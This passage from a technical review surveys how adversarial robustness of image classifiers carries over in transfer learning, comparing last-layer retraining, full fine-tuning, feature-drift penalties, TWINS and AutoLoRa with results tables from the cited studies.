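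Adversarial pretraining can make features much more stable. In a smaller experiment on drawings of simple shapes, Nern and colleagues found that an attack at 16/255 moved an ordinary network's features by 23.8 on average and an adversarially trained network's by 2.3. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) analyzes a simplified kind of data theoretically. In its model, some networks that minimize the ordinary pretraining loss remain fragile after standard training on a new task, while adversarial pretraining can produce features that make the new classifier robust.

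### Retraining only the last layer

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, tested how much robustness transfers when the features are kept fixed. They trained a new last layer on unaltered target images and attacked the resulting networks with 20-step PGD. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The last column is for networks trained adversarially from scratch on the target dataset.

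| Source | Target | Limit | Standard backbone | Adversarial backbone | Adversarial training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.00 | 17.70 | 45.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0.00 | 11.63 | 22.76 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 0.01 | 22.66 | 53.11 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 0.05 | 15.21 | 29.54 |

Standard training from scratch, the matched control, gave 0.00% on both targets at 8/255, so the adversarial backbones did transfer some robustness without any adversarial training on the target. But they reached only 39% to 51% of the robust accuracy achieved by adversarial training from scratch. The shortfall on CIFAR-10 is probably larger, because the 45.84% from-scratch baseline comes from the overfitted network of Mądry and colleagues.

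Shafahi and colleagues wrote that their CIFAR-10 classifier kept most of the robustness of its ImageNet source network, which had a robust accuracy of about 27%. Robust accuracies on the two datasets are hard to compare, because sorting images into ten classes is much easier than sorting them into 1,000. The attack overturned about 54% of the source network's correct answers on ImageNet and 74% of the new classifier's on CIFAR-10, so by this measure the new classifier was more fragile than its source.

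Less robustness carries over to new classes, even when the images come from the same dataset. The team adversarially trained a network on half of CIFAR-100's classes and then retrained its last layer on unaltered images. Robust accuracy was 25.16% for the same 50 classes and 15.86% for the other 50.

A new last layer can also reduce robustness even when the task stays the same. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) found that retraining the last layer on unaltered images could raise clean accuracy, but robustness fell by more than accuracy rose. Shafahi and colleagues saw no such loss when they retrained the last layers of CIFAR networks on unaltered images from the original dataset. The bound allows both results because a new layer can put more weight on the less stable features, but doesn't have to.

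Training the last layer adversarially helps it avoid those features. In *TWINS*, Liu and colleagues froze the weights of an adversarially pretrained ResNet-50 but let its normalization statistics adapt to the target data. At 8/255, switching from standard to adversarial training of the last layer raised robust accuracy from 0.67% to 12.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.01% to 36.17% on Caltech256. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier reached 46.6% on CIFAR-10 by adversarially tuning only the last layer, but their backbone was pretrained on small images like CIFAR's.

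Shafahi and colleagues also replaced the single new layer with several. On a standard ImageNet backbone, five hidden layers appeared to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.05% or less to 6.61% under PGD. The team suspected that vanishing gradients had weakened the attack, so they tried one with a different loss, which reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Networks built on the adversarial backbone stayed robust under that second attack.

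### When target images are scarce

Freezing pretrained features helps most when the target dataset is small. Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-100 training images per class and compared three methods: adversarial training from scratch, adversarial fine-tuning of an adversarially pretrained ImageNet network, and standard training of a new last layer on the same network. With very few images per class, last-layer training gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave the highest robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy stayed below that of last-layer training. Adversarial training from scratch did worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both measures.

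A last layer for 100 classes on this backbone has about 205,000 weights, far fewer than the whole network, so it has less capacity to overfit. It also uses features that already have some resistance to attack. Adversarial fine-tuning has to learn resistance from the target images, and it took three times as long in these experiments.

Liu and colleagues also found that pretraining helped substantially when they adversarially fine-tuned the whole ResNet-50 on small datasets. On a dataset of 200 bird species with about 30 training images each, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD was 3.7% when training from scratch, 19.7% after standard pretraining and 26.6% after adversarial pretraining. On a dataset of 120 dog breeds with 100 training images each, the figures were 3.6%, 13.3% and 19.8%.

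These gains of 16 to 23 points are much larger than those on CIFAR-10, and overfitting in the networks trained from scratch is unlikely to explain them. Those networks had clean accuracies of only 12.4% on birds and 7.3% on dogs, even though Liu and colleagues trained them twice as long as the pretrained ones. They had barely learned the tasks. Much of the benefit of pretraining was therefore that the network could recognize the classes at all.

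### Where in the network the robustness sits

Retraining only the last layer often leaves clean accuracy low, so people usually retrain more of the network. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness under Transfer Learning*, Davchev, Korres and colleagues (2019) pretrained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, then retrained its last layer, its last 18 layers or all its layers on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under PGD at about 8/255.

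| Pretraining | Layers retrained | Standard retraining | Adversarial retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | All | 0.0 | 36.1 |
| Standard | Last | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | Last 18 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard | All | 0.0 | 39.2 |
| Adversarial | Last | 12.0 | 20.3 |
| Adversarial | Last 18 | 12.5 | 39.1 |
| Adversarial | All | 0.0 | 41.3 |

Standard retraining of the last 18 layers raised clean accuracy from 64.9% to 84.6% without any loss of robustness. Retraining the whole network raised clean accuracy further, to 91.4%, but reduced robust accuracy to zero.

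When the whole network was adversarially retrained, adversarial pretraining added 5.2 points over training from scratch, and standard pretraining added 3.1. The attacks during pretraining therefore account for only 2.1 points, about three standard errors. The gain over training from scratch may be overstated, because Davchev and colleagues mention no early stopping. How well a standard backbone works also depends on the task, since Ngnawé and colleagues found that such backbones can fail almost completely under adversarial fine-tuning.

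In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) tested how standard fine-tuning affects robustness as more layers are retrained, adding a few layers at a time from the end of the network towards the beginning. They fine-tuned one wide residual network from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 and another from CIFAR-10 to house numbers. Clean accuracy rose each time they retrained more layers. Robust accuracy rose at first, because the network classified more unperturbed images correctly, and then fell almost to zero.

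Robustness depends on the early layers. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) split networks into six parts, reset some parts to random weights and retrained those while keeping the others fixed. They used the same dataset for the original training and the retraining, so a change of task could not affect the results. On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining only the early parts made ordinary networks robust, but retraining only the late parts this way did not. Standard retraining of the first two parts removed the robustness of adversarially trained networks but hardly changed their clean accuracy.

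In an 18-layer ResNet, the gain from adversarial retraining levelled off after the first seven layers. On ImageNet, the middle of the network also mattered. Siddiqui and Breuel concluded that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. The results of Davchev and colleagues support the claim that robust early layers are necessary, but not that they are sufficient when the task changes. With the same robust early layers, adversarial retraining of the last 18 layers gave 39.1%, while standard retraining gave 12.5%.

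### Full fine-tuning at smaller perturbation limits

The robustness that remains after full fine-tuning depends strongly on the perturbation limit. At a limit of half a colour step, the adversarially pretrained ImageNet network of Zhang, Sang and colleagues had 66.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Nern and colleagues measured 38.4% for a different ImageNet network at one step. At eight steps, their network adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-100 had 3.9% after full fine-tuning, compared with 42.2% when fine-tuning changed only the last layer.

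Full fine-tuning left the ImageNet network more robust than linear probing did, at 38.4% compared with 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 63.5% compared with 0% on clothing. The network's features had been very unstable on these enlarged images, and fine-tuning made them more stable. Some of this robustness may have little to do with pretraining, because ordinary networks can also withstand very small changes, and no network was trained from scratch for comparison.

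*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked adversarial robustness during fine-tuning across 231 models and seven methods. It attributes the loss of robustness to non-robust features that networks learn as they fit the target data. Fine-tuning can also remove robustness to blur and noise. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) tested two convolutional networks that data augmentation had made more robust to such corruptions on ImageNet. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, they were no more robust to these corruptions than an ordinary network.

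### Penalties that hold the features in place

A compromise between fixing the backbone and retraining it freely is to penalize changes in its features, as the DELTA method does. Shafahi and colleagues adapted a method called learning without forgetting, which researchers had developed to stop networks from losing old skills as they learn new ones. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they minimized

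$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|g_\theta(x)-g_0(x)\|_2,$$

where $g_0(x)$ is the list of features from the original backbone, $g_\theta(x)$ is the list from the network as it trains, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. All the training images were unaltered. For the first half of training, only the last layer learned, and then the whole network did. These are the results for a backbone that moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, at 8/255.

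| Penalty $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Backbone fixed | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With $\lambda$ = 0.005, clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with a fixed backbone, at almost the same robust accuracy. The penalty thus retains the backbone's robustness with less loss of clean accuracy, but it adds little further robustness. Even the best robust accuracy in the table is 27 points below that of adversarial training from scratch.

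During pretraining, Chen, Hu and colleagues penalized the distance between the features of each clean image and those of its adversarial version. During fine-tuning, they limited how much the retrained layers could amplify any remaining difference. Amplification multiplies from layer to layer, so five layers that each enlarge a difference by up to 1.5 times can enlarge it by up to 7.6 times. With both changes, the network inherited up to about 28% more robustness than an ordinary fine-tuned network with the same clean accuracy, again without adversarial examples from the target.

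*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes another approach, which leaves the backbone unchanged and uses a separate network to change each image before the backbone receives it. This network is trained without access to the backbone.

### Adversarial fine-tuning with TWINS

A penalty on feature drift seems much less useful when the fine-tuning is itself adversarial. Liu and colleagues added one while adversarially fine-tuning a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet. They also tried a method that keeps training on selected source images alongside the target images. Neither method improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy.

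The team suggested that these methods keep the network too close to its starting point. This need not contradict the results of Shafahi and colleagues, because in standard fine-tuning only the penalty discourages fragile features. Adversarial fine-tuning already discourages them, so adding the penalty may mostly hinder learning.

TWINS, the alternative that Liu and colleagues proposed, preserves only the statistics in the network's batch normalization layers. Such a layer rescales each feature $h$ to

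$$\hat h=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. Ordinary fine-tuning replaces the values from the source dataset with values from the target. TWINS trains two copies of the network that share their weights. One copy uses the statistics of the current target images, and the other keeps those from ImageNet. The attack targets the first copy, half of the resulting adversarial examples pass through each copy, and the shared weights learn from both losses. After training, only the first copy is needed.

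The table gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255. For the main results, Liu and colleagues ran each experiment twice and reported results for the more robust network. They also published averages over three runs.

| Target | Plain adversarial fine-tuning, main result | TWINS, main result | Plain, average of three | TWINS, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.46 | 49.81 | 47.56 | 48.99 |
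| CIFAR-100 | 23.47 | 26.73 | 24.93 | 26.06 |
| Caltech256 | 43.85 | 43.69 | 43.39 | 42.43 |
| Birds | 22.82 | 22.33 | 23.25 | 21.89 |
| Dogs | 12.30 | 14.37 | 11.90 | 13.95 |

TWINS raised robust accuracy by an average of 1.2 points in the main results, but by only 0.5 points in the three-run averages, where robust accuracy was lower on Caltech256 and birds. Given the spread between runs, only the loss on birds and the gain on dogs are clear. Clean accuracy improved more consistently, with gains of 1.6 to 5.8 points across all the datasets.

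Some of TWINS's robustness gain may come from less overfitting. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 2.6 points higher than that of plain adversarial fine-tuning at the end of training, but only 0.2 points higher when each network was at its best checkpoint. The ImageNet statistics also contribute, since replacing them with neutral values (mean 0, standard deviation 1) lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

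The choice of backbone can matter more than the fine-tuning method. The main experiments used a backbone pretrained with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Replacing it with one pretrained at 8/255 raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 from 23.47% to 27.71%, which is higher than TWINS reached with the original backbone.

In *AutoLoRa*, Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023) also judged the robustness gain from TWINS to be slight. They found that the updates that help with clean images often point in very different directions from those that help with adversarial ones, which makes training unstable and sensitive to its settings. In their method, a small added branch learns from the clean images, while the backbone learns from the adversarial ones, guided by the branch's predictions. The branch adds less than 5% to the number of weights and is discarded after training.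 They report higher robust accuracy than TWINS across their target datasets, without tuning the settings separately for each one.

### Higher clean accuracy is a separate benefit

Adversarial pretraining can also improve accuracy on unaltered images, which is easy to confuse with a gain in robustness. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman and colleagues compared how well networks with standard and adversarial pretraining transferred to 12 target datasets. They used only standard training on the target datasets and measured only clean accuracy. These are four of the 12 results, in percent.

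| Target | Fixed backbone, standard | Fixed backbone, adversarial | Full fine-tuning, standard | Full fine-tuning, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.31 | 95.53 | 97.63 | 98.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.14 | 81.08 | 85.99 | 89.04 |
| Aircraft | 38.69 | 44.14 | 86.57 | 86.24 |
| Flowers | 91.90 | 91.84 | 97.04 | 97.21 |

Adversarial pretraining gave higher clean accuracy on 11 of the 12 datasets with a fixed backbone. With full fine-tuning, it did so on 10, mostly by about a point or less. The comparison somewhat favours adversarial pretraining, because each figure is the best result over several architectures and training settings, and the adversarially pretrained networks were also tried with several perturbation limits, which gave them more chances at a high score.

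The gains are surprising because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet. One architecture's ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.1%, while its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after transfer rose from 97.8% to 98.7%. Salman and colleagues suggest that robust features are better general descriptions of images, and that this can outweigh the lower ImageNet accuracy.

Shafahi and colleagues found the opposite with a fixed ImageNet backbone. Their standard network had a clean accuracy of 90.5% on CIFAR-10, and their adversarially trained one had 88.3%. The strength of the pretraining attack may explain part of the difference in results, since Salman and colleagues tried many strengths and found that the best one varied widely between target datasets. The attacks that worked best for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were stronger than those for the other ten datasets. When the team shrank the other datasets'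 images to 32×32 pixels and enlarged them again, they followed the same pattern as CIFAR, so image resolution seems to explain much of this variation.

An adversarially pretrained network can lose robustness during fine-tuning and still have high clean accuracy. The ImageNet network that Nern and colleagues fully fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified 98.6% of unaltered images correctly, but only 38.4% when an attacker could change each colour value by one step.
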